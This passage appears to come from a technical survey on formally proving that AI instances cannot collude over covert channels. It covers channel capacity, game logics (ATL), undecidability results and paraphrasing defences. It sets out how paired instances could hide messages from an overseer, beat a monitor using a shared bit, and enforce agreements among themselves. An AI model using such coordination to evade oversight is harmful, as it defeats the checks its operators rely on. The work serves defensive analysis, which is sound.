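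Under their own definition, a covert channel from u to v exists if the two can use the system to simulate a communication channel with a capacity above zero. More precisely, there must be corrupted versions of u and v that use the same kinds of messages as the honest ones and create such a channel, while the system looks the same to everyone else. If the security policy already allows u and v to communicate, only the increase in capacity over the honest system counts. This version applies to AI instances that exchange reports.

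To compute the capacity, Hélouët and Roumy consider systems that keep returning to one control state. Between visits, the rest of the system brings u to a point where it can make a choice, and v then observes something. Each cycle from the control state back to itself is one use of the channel.

One application is a central computer that collects data from field stations over an unreliable line. The computer may reply only that a packet arrived or that it was lost, and auditors check that it has every packet it acknowledged, so it can't claim to have received a lost packet. But it can report a packet that arrived as lost, which only causes an unnecessary retransmission. A station can't tell a false report of loss from a true one. The audit reduces the capacity of this hidden channel but doesn't eliminate it. If the line loses one packet in ten, the formula gives a capacity of 0.763 bits per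 packet.

This definition doesn't provide a general search procedure, because there are infinitely many corrupted versions of u and v to try. Hélouët and Roumy suggest limiting the memory of the attackers. Their calculation also leaves out timing and assumes that earlier uses of the channel don't affect later ones. These are strong restrictions for AI instances that keep a record of their conversation.

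### Codes that never fail

*On the Computation of Covert Channel Capacity* (Asarin and Dima, 2010) models the channel without probabilities, as a transducer, which is a machine with finitely many states that reads one input symbol and produces one output symbol at each step. The sender and receiver know how the machine works, but the same input may have several possible outputs, and neither of them controls which one comes out.

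The two users need a dictionary, meaning a set of input words of equal length such that no two can ever produce the same output. If N(n) is the size of the largest dictionary with words of length n, the capacity is the long-run value of

(1/n) log₂ N(n).

(Strictly, it is the upper limit as n grows.) One of Asarin and Dima's examples has four inputs arranged in a ring. Input a comes out as a or b, b as b or c, c as c or d, and d as d or a. Only neighbours can be confused, so the sender can safely use at most two inputs, such as a and c, and the capacity is one bit per step.

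With five inputs in such a ring, the sender can still safely use only two in a single step. Over two steps, the five pairs aa, bc, ce, db and ed are all safe, because any two of them have inputs that are not neighbours in at least one position. Five messages in two steps come to 1.16 bits per step. An analyst who measured a single step and squared the number of messages would expect only four. Asarin and Dima give this ring as a case that one of their exact calculation methods cannot handle.

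An algorithm can provably check whether a given dictionary is safe, provided that a finite-state machine can describe the dictionary. Bounds on the capacity have also been proved. For the ring of four, which has a true capacity of 1 bit, one of the general lower bounds gives 0.415 bits, and the growth in the number of possible outputs gives an upper bound of 2 bits. A defender has to rely on the upper bound, which here is twice the true capacity.

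The upper bound is exact if each input has only one possible result in each state. A formatting program that turns each wording into one fixed form is such a channel, and it carries exactly one bit per report if two forms remain. For machines with several possible outputs per input, Asarin and Dima only conjecture that the capacity is computable in general.

Benattar, Bérard and colleagues, in *Covert Channels with Sequential Transducers*, define a covert channel by three transducers in a row. An encoder turns a binary message into actions by the sender, the system turns these into events that the receiver sees, and a decoder turns the events back into a message. A channel exists if some encoder and decoder can return every binary message intact, except for up to k bits missing from the end because of delays. The sender can make up for the missing bits by repeating each bit k + 1 times. Benattar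 and colleagues also prove that if any code works, so does a simple one in which, after a fixed opening, one sequence of actions stands for 0 and another for 1.

Their definition also distinguishes channels from repeated interference. In one of their systems, the sender has only one possible action, and every event the receiver sees proves that the sender has acted at least once. The interference can go on forever, but the sender cannot encode a message with only one symbol.

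Benattar and colleagues left open whether an algorithm could decide if a system contains such a channel. According to the later *Covert Channel Synthesis for Transducers*, no algorithm can do this for every system, but an efficient one exists for functional systems, in which each input sequence has at most one output. Fixed-format output can shrink the channel, and this result gives it another advantage over random rewriting, since whatever channel remains is easier to analyse.

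### Corrupted users against the protocol

Hélouët, Zeitoun and Degorre treated the search for covert channels as a game. According to Benattar and colleagues, the method turns a communication protocol into an infinite game, with transducers for encoding and decoding messages of any length. The corrupted users play against the protocol, and a covert channel exists if they have a winning strategy. Under certain restrictions, an algorithm can decide whether they do. The formula ⟨⟨A,B⟩⟩ F harm describes the same kind of game, except that the team's goal is harm instead of communication.

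*Distributed Synthesis with Incomparable Information* (Bérard, Haddad and colleagues, 2010) studies a related game in which noise separates the players. In the basic case, a sender and a receiver form a team, and an opponent between them can distort the messages within fixed rules. The team needs strategies that meet a stated requirement whatever the opponent does. The paper proves that an algorithm can decide whether such strategies exist, even for longer chains of players, although the bound on its running time is a tower of exponentials that gets taller with each added player. If the requirement may also refer to the messages after distortion, the problem is undecidable even for two players.

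In one example, the opponent secretly chooses at the start whether to copy every bit or flip every bit, and the receiver's output must always equal the sender's input. The team has no winning strategy because the receiver doesn't know which the opponent chose. But this result depends on requiring even the first bit to be correct immediately. If a delay of one step is allowed, the team can agree that the sender will always begin with 0. The first bit then shows the receiver whether the opponent is flipping, so it can read every later bit correctly and the line becomes a perfect channel. A proof that the team cannot win such a game therefore applies only to the exact goal the analyst specified.

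### Certain success and probable success

The definitions that leave out probabilities all require the message to arrive with no chance of error. The highest rate a channel can carry under this condition is its zero-error capacity, which can be far below its Shannon capacity.

Take a channel that carries one binary symbol at a time and flips one in ten at random. Its Shannon capacity is

1 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.531 bits.

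A channel's zero-error capacity is 0 if noise can turn any string of symbols into any other string of the same length, because the receiver can never be sure which string the sender chose.

Suppose that the safe's code is 0 or 1 with equal probability, B has one try, and A can reach B only through this channel. If the model treats the noise as a player outside the coalition, like the random paraphraser, the formula ⟨⟨A,B⟩⟩ F harm is false, however many symbols A sends. Yet one symbol raises B's chance of typing the right code from 1/2 to 9/10. If A sends the code three times and B goes with the majority, they succeed 97.2% of the time, or 99.1% if A sends it five times. To rule out such success rates, the claim of collusion resistance has to include a probability, for example that no strategies of A and B make harm more than 60% likely.

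Shannon capacity doesn't give the probability that an attacker learns the secret. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (Mestel, 2019) repeats an example from Smith in which a system reveals an entire secret one time in eight and otherwise reveals nothing. If the secret is a random 128-bit key, the attacker has a one-in-eight chance of learning all of it, but the average leak is only 16 bits, the same as for a system that always reveals 16 bits and leaves 112 to guess.

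Min-capacity measures the improvement in a single guess. It is the logarithm of the largest factor by which one use of the channel can raise the chance of guessing a secret. Mestel gives the formula

log₂ Σ maxₓ p(y|x), summed over all outputs y,

where p(y|x) is the probability that input x produces output y. For each output, we take the highest probability that any input gives it, and then add these up. In the flipping channel, this is 0.9 for each of the two outputs, so the sum is 1.8 and the min-capacity is 0.848 bits. The factor of 1.8 is the rise from 1/2 to 9/10. In Smith's example, the chance rises from 2⁻¹²⁸ to about 1/8, which comes to 125 bits.

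The table below compares the three measures for the channels in this section. The last column assumes that all inputs are equally likely, and the bottom row assumes that the two possible outputs of each input are equally likely.

| Channel | Shannon capacity | Zero-error capacity | Min-capacity | Chance of a correct guess, before and after one use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips one symbol in ten | 0.531 | 0 | 0.848 | 1/2, 9/10 |
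| False reports of loss, with one packet in ten really lost | 0.763 | 0 | 0.926 | 1/2, 19/20 |
| Each event rules out one of three choices | 0.585 | 0 | 0.585 | 1/3, 1/2 |
| Ring of four inputs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4, 1/2 |

Even when success must be certain, zero-error capacity is the right test only if B has to know the secret exactly. Suppose the code is 1, 2 or 3, and the keypad allows two tries. Without a signal, B opens the safe with probability 2/3. If A can use the channel in the third row, B learns one code that is wrong, tries the other two and always opens the safe. The formula ⟨⟨A,B⟩⟩ F harm is then true, although the channel's zero-error capacity is 0. An analyst therefore can't infer collusion resistance from the capacity and has to solve the game.

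A long-run rate can also hide a leak that builds up slowly. Mestel studied deterministic systems with finitely many states in which both users can act repeatedly, and proved that the total leak grows either linearly or logarithmically with time. An efficient algorithm can determine which. Mestel calls logarithmic growth safe and linear growth dangerous. But suppose that A may send one fixed signal, at most once, in any of 1,023 rounds, and that B keeps count. Including silence, there are 1,024 possible patterns, or ten bits. With this scheme, the average leak per round tends to zero as the number of rounds grows, yet after 1,023 rounds B can identify one code out of 1,024 with certainty. If the harm has to happen only once, the total leaked before B's last chance to act matters more than the rate.

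## What has been proved about coalitions that communicate

The safe example was easy to solve because B acts only once and has at most 256 strategies. AI instances may act many times, and each may keep a record of what it has seen. No general method can determine whether ⟨⟨A,B⟩⟩ F harm is true in games of this kind. Such a method does exist if A and B can share everything they see, but if they have only a narrow channel, the problem is as hard as it is with no channel.

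### Why separate histories defeat every algorithm

Model checking means using an algorithm to determine whether a formula is true in a given game structure. In their paper on ATL, Alur and colleagues announced that this problem is undecidable for players with imperfect information and full memory, so no algorithm gives the right answer for every game structure. They relied on unpublished work by Yannakakis. Dima and Ţiplea formally proved the result in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011).

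Any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can be converted into a three-player game in which two allies try to keep the game out of an error state and the third player opposes them. The allies can succeed forever exactly when the machine never halts. No algorithm can tell for every machine whether it halts, so none can tell for every such game whether the allies can succeed.

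The machine's tape has no limit, so the game's finitely many states cannot store it. Dima and Ţiplea store it in the set of plays that could have happened so far. The opponent chooses between branches at certain points, and each ally notices only some of these choices. Each possible play stands for one cell of the tape or for a divider between two cells. Ally 1 cannot tell a certain cell from the divider to its right, and ally 2 cannot tell that divider from the next cell.

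If "move right" is the only safe action for ally 1 in the first cell's play, ally 1 also has to play it in the divider's play, because its strategy must be uniform. This puts the divider in a state where ally 2 has to answer with the same action, and ally 2 then has to play it in the next cell too. The allies have thus moved the machine's reading head one cell along just by following the rule that they must act alike in situations they cannot tell apart.

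This trouble doesn't arise with a single player who has a partial view, because an algorithm can track the set of states that the player considers possible, and a finite game has only finitely many such sets. With two players, what A should do depends on what B may have seen, and what B should do depends on what A may have seen. Each round can add another level to this reasoning, so no finite summary works for every game.

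Dima and Ţiplea's formula is about avoiding an error forever, while the collusion formula is about reaching harm. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2017) state in *Decidability results for ATL with imperfect information and perfect recall* that the problem is undecidable in the second case too, and they credit the proof to Peterson, Reif and Azhar.

This undecidability is worse for defenders than for attackers. If A and B can force harm, they can force it within some fixed number of rounds, because each round has only finitely many possible outcomes. A program that tries all pairs of strategies for one round, then for two, and so on, will therefore eventually find a pair that works. If A and B can't force harm, the search never ends. An analyst can still prove that a particular system is safe, as in the example of the safe and its two wordings, but no program can confirm every safe case, since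 running it alongside the search would make the problem decidable.

### When the coalition shares everything it sees

*Model-Checking an Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Knowledge, Imperfect Information, Perfect Recall* (Dima, Enea and Guelev, 2010) makes model checking decidable by changing the meaning of the double brackets. In its logic, the members of a coalition act on their distributed knowledge, which is everything that follows from their combined observations.

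Their example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, who work for the same company. Each morning, each gets a short or a long task, but they never both get the long one. After work, they have to pick up their child from the nursery and do the shopping, but the supermarket closes too early for whoever has the long task. Under the new definition, the couple can make sure that both errands get done, which they cannot do if each acts only on what they have seen themselves.

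A player with the long task has to pick up the child. A player with the short task has to go shopping, because the other might have the long task. But if both have short tasks, both go shopping and nobody picks up the child.

One bit from Alice to Bob would solve this. Alice could tell Bob whether her task is short or long, then shop if it is short and pick up the child if it is long. Bob would do the other errand, which he can always manage. The logic doesn't measure how much communication is needed, because it only compares no communication with complete sharing.

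The algorithm tracks two sets of states. The larger contains all the states that fit what the coalition has jointly observed, and the smaller contains those in which the coalition may not have reached its goal yet. The smaller set is necessary because a coalition may reach its goal without noticing. For example, two instances might corrupt a backup without being able to see when the damage takes effect. The coalition wins if it can empty the smaller set whatever happens. Each state of the game is in both sets, only in the larger one, or in neither, so a game with n states has at most 3ⁿ such pairs, which is a finite number but already about 3.5 billion for 20 states.

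A coalition that shares one view is in effect a single player. We can replace A and B with a player AB that sees whatever either of them sees and chooses an action for each. For a version of ATL in which every coalition has one indistinguishability relation, a general translation leaves only single-player coalitions and preserves the truth of every formula. If two AI instances can communicate freely, we can therefore analyse collusion between them by asking what one untrusted model could do with the inputs and permissions of both.

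This gives a useful test even when the real channel is narrow. Taking information away from B cannot help the pair, so if AB cannot force harm, A and B cannot do so through any covert channel. Suppose the safe has a two-digit code, A sees the first digit, and neither instance sees the second. Players with perfect information could open the safe, so a test that assumes perfect information is inconclusive. AB has to guess the second digit and so cannot force the safe open, which proves collusion resistance however much the channel can carry. In the original example, A knows the whole code, so AB can open the safe and the size of the channel matters.

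One feature of the logic suits AI instances badly. Dima and colleagues imagine a virtual supervisor that collects the members' observations and tells each member what to do, but passes on nothing else. Once the coalition breaks up, each member knows only what it has seen for itself. An AI instance that has read a hidden message may keep it in its context. Suppose the keypad stays locked for the first round, and consider the claim

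⟨⟨A,B⟩⟩ X ⟨⟨B⟩⟩ F open,

where X means "in the next round". It states that A and B can use the first round to put B in a position to open the safe alone. With a virtual supervisor, this is false because B never learns the code. A real B that had read A's message could open the safe. The test with AB is therefore reliable for the plain collusion formula, but not for formulas in which one ability is nested inside another.

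### Narrow channels are as hard as none

In *Characterizing the Decidability of Finite State Automata Team Games with Communication*, Coulombe and Lynch (2022) studied games in which two allies can share some but not all of what they see. In each round, an opponent feeds two bits into a machine with finitely many states. Each ally sees one of these bits and replies with a bit of its own. The allies win if the machine reaches one of their winning states. Without communication, no algorithm can determine for every such machine whether the allies can force a win.

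Coulombe and Lynch then let the allies send each other bits on a fixed schedule. The results depend on the rate.

| Communication between the allies | Can an algorithm solve every game? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| Less than one bit per round on average in each direction | No |
| One bit in each direction in every round, before the allies reply | Yes, with polynomial memory |
| One bit in one direction in every round, before the allies reply, and none in the other | Yes, with exponential memory |
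| At least one bit per round in one direction, and some but less than one in the other | Unknown |

They conjecture that the unknown case is decidable.

The proof for narrow channels fills the channel with useless data. If the allies can exchange one bit each in every second round, Coulombe and Lynch change the game so that, in those rounds, each ally has to enter a bit that only the other has seen, and a wrong entry loses the game. The allies have to use the whole exchange to share these bits, so they can't use it to discuss the original game, which continues in the rounds between. They can therefore win the new game with the channel exactly when they could win the old one without it, so an algorithm for the new game would also solve the old one.

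Irregular schedules need more care, because the allies might save up capacity. The general construction first builds up a backlog of private bits that the other ally will have to enter later, so the channel always has something to carry. At the end, the machine checks every bit of the backlog.

Narrowing a covert channel may therefore stop A and B from causing harm without making this any easier to prove. The one-bit threshold matches the one private bit that each ally receives per round, so it does not apply to every game. An AI instance may read thousands of words between messages. By the same reasoning, sharing all of that information would need a much wider channel, and a covert channel of a few bits would be well inside the hard range.

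The hard games are artificial, however. Few real systems would punish two instances for failing to pass on random bits, and an analyst may be able to use the structure of a particular system to make the problem easier. Coulombe and Lynch also warn against applying their results directly to real games, where many of the available actions may be equivalent or plainly bad. They do not settle the case of noisy channels. They expect a similar cutoff that depends on the channel's capacity, but note that small chances of error might add up over a game of unlimited length. Another open case is a channel whose size depends on what the players do. This would be common among language models, because A can often create more variants by writing a longer report.

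*Capacity ATL* (Ballot, Malvone and colleagues, 2023), a logic with a similar name, uses "capacity" differently, to mean a set of actions that a player secretly has available throughout the game. Its formulas can express whether a coalition can discover another player's capacity, which might help to model a monitor that doesn't know whether an instance is honest. The logic does not limit how many bits pass between players.

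### Coordinating moves within a round

Allies may need to communicate even when all players know the current state and the full history, because they still don't know what the others are choosing at that moment. Another family of games models this with numerical limits on how much information about the current moves can flow within a team and between opposing teams. There are algorithms for solving these games, as well as complexity bounds. Because all players share the same history, the chains of private observations that make other games undecidable cannot build up.

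An example shows why both kinds of flow matter. Suppose A and B each choose one of two servers to attack, while a monitor chooses one to watch. All three choose at once, and there is only one attempt. The attack succeeds only if A and B choose the same server and the monitor watches the other. If the pair follows a fixed plan that the monitor knows, the attack always fails, so they have to choose at random. If they choose independently, they pick the same server half the time, and the monitor is watching the other one in half of those cases, so their chance of success is 1/4.

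If A tosses a coin and can send B the resulting bit before they act, they always pick the same server and succeed with probability 1/2. If the monitor also receives the bit before choosing which server to watch, it can watch the one they pick, and a pair that relies on the bit has no chance. A monitor that reads the bit only after the round cannot use it to stop them in that round.

The pair could also reach 1/2 without a channel if both instances had the same random number in their inputs and the monitor could not see it. A bound on what A sends to B would not rule this out, so a model of the system has to include any shared source of randomness.

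These games do not cover the safe example, where A knows a fact about the state that B lacks. An analyst with that kind of problem cannot simply apply the algorithms for these games and treat the limit on information flow as the capacity of the covert channel.

### When a name is all that players need to send

Bouyer and Thomasset study communication-graph games with unlimited messages. They look for Nash equilibria, which is a different problem from checking the collusion formula. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. The players see every state of the game but only their neighbours' actions, so if one breaks an agreement, the others may notice the result without knowing who is responsible.

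In the paper's five-player example, players 2, 3 and 4 can each gain by breaking the agreement, and each would cause the same visible change. Players 0 and 1 can punish any one of them, but the right punishment depends on who did it. In one version, player 0 sees the actions of players 3 and 4 and can send messages to player 1. Player 0 names the culprit if it is 3 or 4, so player 1 can infer from silence that it was player 2. Both punishers then know which punishment to use, which makes breaking the agreement unprofitable. In another version, player 0 sees only player 4's actions, so neither punisher can tell player 2 from player 3, and the agreement fails.

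Bouyer and Thomasset prove that, for an equilibrium, players never need to do more than stay silent until a deviation becomes visible and then pass the deviator's name from neighbour to neighbour. With five players, there are six possible messages (five names and silence), which take less than 2.6 bits. A limit of a few bits per message would therefore do little to stop AI instances with separate goals from enforcing an agreement among themselves. A tighter limit would delay the name, and by the time it arrived the game could have reached a state where punishment no longer works.

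The result depends on everyone seeing the state. Payoffs depend only on the states visited, so the only relevant information the players lack is the culprit's identity. In the safe example, by contrast, B needs the code, and a player's name would not help. Bouyer and Thomasset find equilibria by constructing a two-player game that records who suspects whom. This game can be exponentially larger than the original, but its size stays polynomial if the original has few players relative to its size and every action is always available.

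### Restrictions that make the problem decidable

Under several restrictions, an algorithm again exists for players with imperfect information. Each restriction amounts to an assumption about how the AI instances are set up.

The condition closest to complete sharing is that all coalition members have the same observations. This would fit instances that read a shared log and have no private inputs. A related condition, used in the A-cast systems of Belardinelli and colleagues, is that whatever an outsider tells one member reaches the whole coalition. Neither condition applies to instances that developers keep apart, but a model with shared observations is still useful as a deliberate overestimate of what those instances can do.

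Ordered observation is less demanding. It requires a ranking of the players in which each sees everything that those below it see. A checker and a writer meet this condition if the checker receives everything the writer receives, plus some material of its own. In the safe example, A could rank above B if it also saw everything B sees. No such ranking exists if each instance has a private input that the other lacks. Developers often set up instances this way to keep them independent, and so lose the guarantee that an algorithm exists. According to Berthon and colleagues, the guarantee still holds if the ranking changes during play, or even lapses for limited periods. But in general, the algorithm's running time grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials as the number of players increases.

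Berthon and colleagues also prove that these results extend to ATL\*, an extension of ATL that allows more complex statements about time. If an algorithm can solve the basic games in some class, and starting any of those games from a later position gives a game that is also in the class, then another algorithm can check every ATL\* formula on games in that class. It checks the innermost claim about ability first and works outwards. This covers formulas such as the one about a checker losing its ability to stop a faulty program.

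Chatterjee and Doyen (2014), in *Games with a Weak Adversary*, prove that some three-player games are decidable when the coalition's opponent also has only a partial view. When one coalition member sees less than the opponent, the problem is complete for doubly exponential time, so any algorithm for it needs that much time in the worst case. The closest practical case is a monitor that sees all of B's inputs but not everything else.

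Removing the players' memory also makes the problem solvable, because each player then has only finitely many strategies and an algorithm can try them all. The memoryless case describes only instances that receive no record of earlier calls, but bounded memory reduces to the same case. Every language model has a finite context, so its memory is always bounded in principle. This is little help in practice, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a context of only 1,000 tokens can take 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different forms.

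A finite horizon is the easiest restriction for developers to enforce, since they can end a run after a set number of rounds, and it works even for instances with full memory. But the number of strategies grows very quickly with the number of rounds. In Coulombe and Lynch's game without communication, an ally's strategy has to specify a reply to every sequence of private bits the ally might have seen. Over three rounds, there are 14 such sequences, so each ally has 2¹⁴ = 16,384 strategies. Over ten rounds, there are 2,046 sequences and more than 10⁶¹⁵ strategies. Good algorithms don't have to try every strategy, but solving even a short game can still be infeasible.

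This difficulty remains even when every action is public. *Combinatorial Games with Incomplete Information* shows that computing optimal strategies is as hard in games with public actions and no chance events during play as in games that allow hidden actions and chance events. A complete log of the instances' actions may help a monitor, but as long as their inputs remain private, the general problem of working out what they can do together is no easier.

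## What has been model-checked so far

The closest published case to collusion over a hidden channel is a model of identity fraud by Belardinelli and colleagues. In it, two players share data privately, and a coalition formula expresses their joint attack. A model-checking algorithm provably exists for this class of models, but Belardinelli and colleagues wrote theirs on paper and did not run a model checker on it.

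### Showing and hiding variables

In these systems, each player controls its own variables. For every variable v and every other player b, a visibility atom vis(v, b) is true when b can see the value of v. Only the owner of v can change this atom, including during play. Players act through commands of the form "if this condition holds, make these changes". The condition may refer only to variables the player can see, and the changes may affect the values of the player's own variables or who sees them.

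Two states look the same to a player if the player sees the same variables with the same values in both. In the safe example, A could copy the code into a variable w and make w visible to B but not to the overseer.

A variable with M values can thus stand in for a message action, but whether B can see the variable also carries information. If w is either true or false, B can see "true", "false" or nothing, so there are three situations, or about 1.58 bits. Ten such variables give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 situations, or almost 16 bits instead of 10. An analyst who wants to limit the channel to M variants has to keep w permanently visible to B or count "hidden" as one of the M.

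Model checking is still undecidable in general with visibility atoms, because every game structure with imperfect information has an equivalent that uses them.

### When outsiders must address the whole coalition

Belardinelli and colleagues get a decidable problem by imposing what they call the A-cast condition. Here A is a whole coalition, which in the safe example would be instances A and B together. Whenever an agent outside the coalition acts, its command must specify which of its variables the coalition can see from then on, and these must be the same for every member. Members may still send each other private messages. The condition doesn't apply to the initial states, so members can start with different private information.

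This helps because, once the initial state and the coalition's strategies are fixed, no member can learn anything that the others could not work out. Anything a member learns later comes either from outsiders, who tell all members the same things, or from other members, whose actions follow from their strategies and what the outsiders said. Belardinelli and colleagues prove a precise version of this for two histories that start in the same state and follow the same strategies. If a chain of histories links the two, and each neighbouring pair in the chain looks the same to some member, then the two histories look the same to every member, so each member acts the same way in both. In general games, reasoning about what the other player may have seen can continue without end, but here it stops at the initial state.

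For each possible history, the algorithm only has to record the first state, the last state and whether the coalition has reached its goal. With 4 initial states and 20 states in total, there are 4 × 20 × 2 = 160 such records and at most 2¹⁶⁰, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸, sets of them. The problem is finite, but it is complete for doubly exponential time in the size of the compact list of commands. The result covers only formulas whose coalitions lie within the chosen coalition.

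Because the condition makes an exception for initial states, a system of AI instances qualifies if each instance gets its private files at the start and all later information from outside goes to both. A private user message or tool result after the start breaks the condition. The safe example also breaks it if the environment picks the code during play and shows it only to A, but not if the four codes are four different initial states. With four initial states, the analyst has to use the subjective interpretation, because otherwise a lucky guess by B would count as an ability.

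If an instance does receive private input during a run, the analyst can restore the condition by letting both instances see that input in the model. At worst, this overestimates what the pair can do, so a proof that they cannot force harm still holds for the real system.

### Collusion against a distance check

The case study is a protocol by Hancke and Kuhn that checks who somebody is and whether they are nearby. A verifier, such as a door lock, shares a secret key with a prover, such as an entry card. In each session, both use the key to compute two new strings of random-looking bits. The verifier then sends random bits and times the replies. For each bit it receives, the prover returns the bit at the same position in the first string if the received bit is 0, or in the second string if it is 1. Correct replies that arrive quickly enough show that the prover is close.

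In a "terrorist fraud", a distant, dishonest prover helps an accomplice near the verifier to pass once, without enabling the accomplice to pass alone later. The Hancke–Kuhn protocol was already known to allow this. The prover sends both strings to the accomplice before the timed phase, so the accomplice can answer every challenge in time, but the strings are useless in the next session.

The model has a verifier and a coalition of two players, the prover P and the accomplice T. The verifier shows its challenges to both P and T, so the system meets the A-cast condition. Belardinelli and colleagues leave out clocks and distances and record only whether P is near or far. They replace the separate challenge bits with a single string, and represent the cryptography by giving P and T separate sets of possible replies, so that T cannot invent a valid reply.

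In simplified notation, the attack exists if

⟨⟨P,T⟩⟩ F (pass ∧ ¬⟨⟨T⟩⟩ F pass-alone).

P and T can get T accepted once, after which T has no strategy of its own for being accepted in a later session. The definition in this paper keeps the whole history, so T still has what it learnt from P when the claim about the later session is evaluated.

Belardinelli and colleagues' printed formula joins the two parts with "implies", but their explanation requires both to be true. An implication is also true when its first part is false, so a model checker could report an attack even if P and T never got past the verifier.

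### What a run would have shown

Belardinelli and colleagues planned to add their algorithm to MCMAS, a model checker for multi-agent systems. MCMAS has no shared variables and treats players as having no memory. To check the case study in MCMAS as it stands, an analyst would need a separate copy of every variable for each step of the longest run.

Running the model would not have discovered the leak either, because T can see P's replies for the dishonest session from the initial state, so P never has to choose to reveal them. The check could only confirm that T can use those replies.

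The coalition formula would also have given an all-or-nothing result, treating partial knowledge of the replies the same as pure guessing. Suppose there are ten challenges. With both strings, 20 bits in total, T always passes. With only the first string, T knows the reply to every 0 and guesses the reply to every 1, so it is right three times in four and passes with probability 0.75¹⁰, or about 5.6%. With pure guessing, T passes about 0.1% of the time.

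In a later, longer manuscript, Belardinelli and colleagues extend the theory to ATL\* and switch to another protocol, SPADE, but still list the implementation as future work. SPADE deters terrorist fraud. Anyone who knows all the replies for one session can calculate the prover's key for that session, and the protocol deliberately lets the holder of an old key pass in later sessions. A prover who helps an accomplice once therefore risks being impersonated permanently. Such deterrence may not work against two copies of one AI model, because one copy has little to fear from the other if they want the same things.

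The attack formula for SPADE has a more serious error. It requires that the accomplice have a strategy for never passing alone, when it should require that the accomplice have no strategy for passing alone. An accomplice can always avoid passing by doing nothing, so even a provably correct algorithm would report a fraud where the deterrent works as intended.

### Adding a limit in bits

The A-cast condition restricts what outsiders tell the coalition but not what members tell each other, and P shows T a complete table of replies. A limit on communication between members is easy to add by giving A one variable with M possible values, which B always sees and the overseer never sees, and having A show B nothing else. The theorem still applies because the condition restricts only outsiders, so an algorithm can decide whether A and B can force harm through a channel of that size.

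This is consistent with Coulombe and Lynch's result that narrow channels leave the problem undecidable. In their games, the opponent gives each ally a new private bit in every round, which the A-cast condition rules out.

A defence that randomly paraphrases messages is an outsider, and it breaks the condition if it shows the rewritten message only to B. The analyst can avoid this by letting A see the rewritten message too, which at worst overestimates what the pair can do. A program that applies a fixed formatting rule doesn't have to be a player, because the values of A's variable can be the formatted messages that B receives.

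### Verification of language-model agents

Work on actual language-model agents mostly addresses other questions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour. Only two verify systems with several agents, and neither uses ATL. One checks how a group of robots divides up its tasks, and the other places a language model inside a finite-state machine as a component that may give any answer. Both treat the whole system as a single machine and check what can happen when it runs.

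If such a check shows that harm can never happen, it proves something stronger than collusion resistance. But in the safe example, harm can happen even without a channel, because B may guess the code. The result would be the same for one wording as for four, so the check couldn't show whether a defence had removed the pair's ability to open the safe.

The review probably missed some relevant work. When Dantas and colleagues repeated their search in September 2026, they found eleven eligible studies outside the original 38. Ten of these had appeared before the first search. They also mention a recent model checker for ATL\* outside their collection, so tools for strategic questions do exist.

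Scale is also a problem, because the verified systems in the review handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while realistic software tasks may take hundreds. One program checks workflows with up to 5,000 steps in under a second, but only for single agents whose workflow is fixed in advance.

The formal description may also be wrong, as with the SPADE formula. In one test, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, translated task descriptions into a formal planning language. Its output was grammatically valid 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. Newer models may do better, but valid syntax is weak evidence that a formula means what its author intended.

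### Free text has to shrink first

Suppose A may write a message of 96 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 150,000. Each token can carry log₂ 150,000, or about 17.2 bits, so the message can carry about 1,650 bits, or roughly 10⁴⁹⁷ possible messages. An overseer would reject most of them as gibberish, but even three bits per token leaves 288 bits, or about 5 × 10⁸⁶ variants, which is too many for any model checker to give each its own state.

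For a single message, the analyst can reduce M to the number of situations A can distinguish, because a fixed strategy uses at most one wording for each. With four possible codes, for example, the pair can do no more with 10⁴⁹⁷ wordings than with four. This reduction makes the model much smaller and gives the same answer as assuming that A tells B everything it knows, but the size of the channel then no longer limits what A can tell B.

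A's input is then still difficult to model. If A has read a long file, the number of possible situations is enormous, and the analyst has to decide which facts in the file could matter to the harm. Simplifying the messages is also risky, because if the model merges two wordings that B can distinguish, the proof covers a smaller channel than the real one. Canonical output avoids this risk by removing the differences in wording from the system itself.

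### Letting a language model propose the strategy

Even a short game can have too many strategies to try one by one. Instead, a program can use a language model to suggest a promising strategy and then check it formally. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (Aruta, Malvone and colleagues, 2026) does this for NatATL, a version of ATL that allows only simple strategies. In the basic form, a strategy is an ordered list of rules, and the player follows the first rule whose condition holds. B's list might be "if the message is 1, type 1; if it is 2, type 2; if it is 3, type 3; otherwise, type 4". The formula sets a limit k on the total size of the conditions in the coalition's lists.

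With four codes and four wordings, A and B need four rules each, and k has to be at least 8. If there are eight basic facts and three logical connectives, the published upper bound on the number of candidate strategies exceeds 10⁷¹, but A and B have only 256 × 256 = 65,536 strategy pairs that behave differently from one another. The bound is so high because it counts every way of writing the rules, including rule lists that produce the same behavior, and the existing checkers search by generating such lists.

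Aruta and colleagues used Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, to propose strategies, and a model checker to accept or reject them. They report 92% accuracy on a new collection of 4,211 problems. The method handled games with up to 50 states, coalitions of up to 11 players and values of k up to 100. Because the checker must certify every accepted strategy, a bad suggestion from the language model cannot lead to a false claim that a strategy works in the modelled game.

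Such a tool could help find collusion, because a certified strategy proves that the coalition can force harm in the model. It can't prove collusion resistance, since the language model may have missed a strategy that works. Even a complete search up to some k would leave out longer strategies. NatATL's limit reflects what people can realistically carry out, but AI instances may be able to follow much longer lists of rules.

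The games in this work also have no hidden information, so a rule for B could refer to the code directly. The checker would accept "if the code is 1, type 1", which the real B cannot follow because it cannot see the code. One remedy is to restrict each player's conditions to facts it can see. Every strategy without memory would then be uniform, and checking a proposed pair would only require following the plays that remain possible. With four wordings, this modified tool could find the eight rules that open the safe. With three, it would find nothing, and the analyst would still need an exhaustive check to prove that A and B cannot be sure of opening it.

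## Paraphrasing: the bound on what survives and the measurements

In the game, paraphrasing is a move that rewords A's message before B reads it. To prove that a system with a paraphraser resists collusion, an analyst needs an upper limit on how much A can still tell B. A short proof gives such a limit for a perfect paraphraser. Experiments with real paraphrasers give only lower limits, because they measure how much gets through with particular codes, and a better code might get more through.

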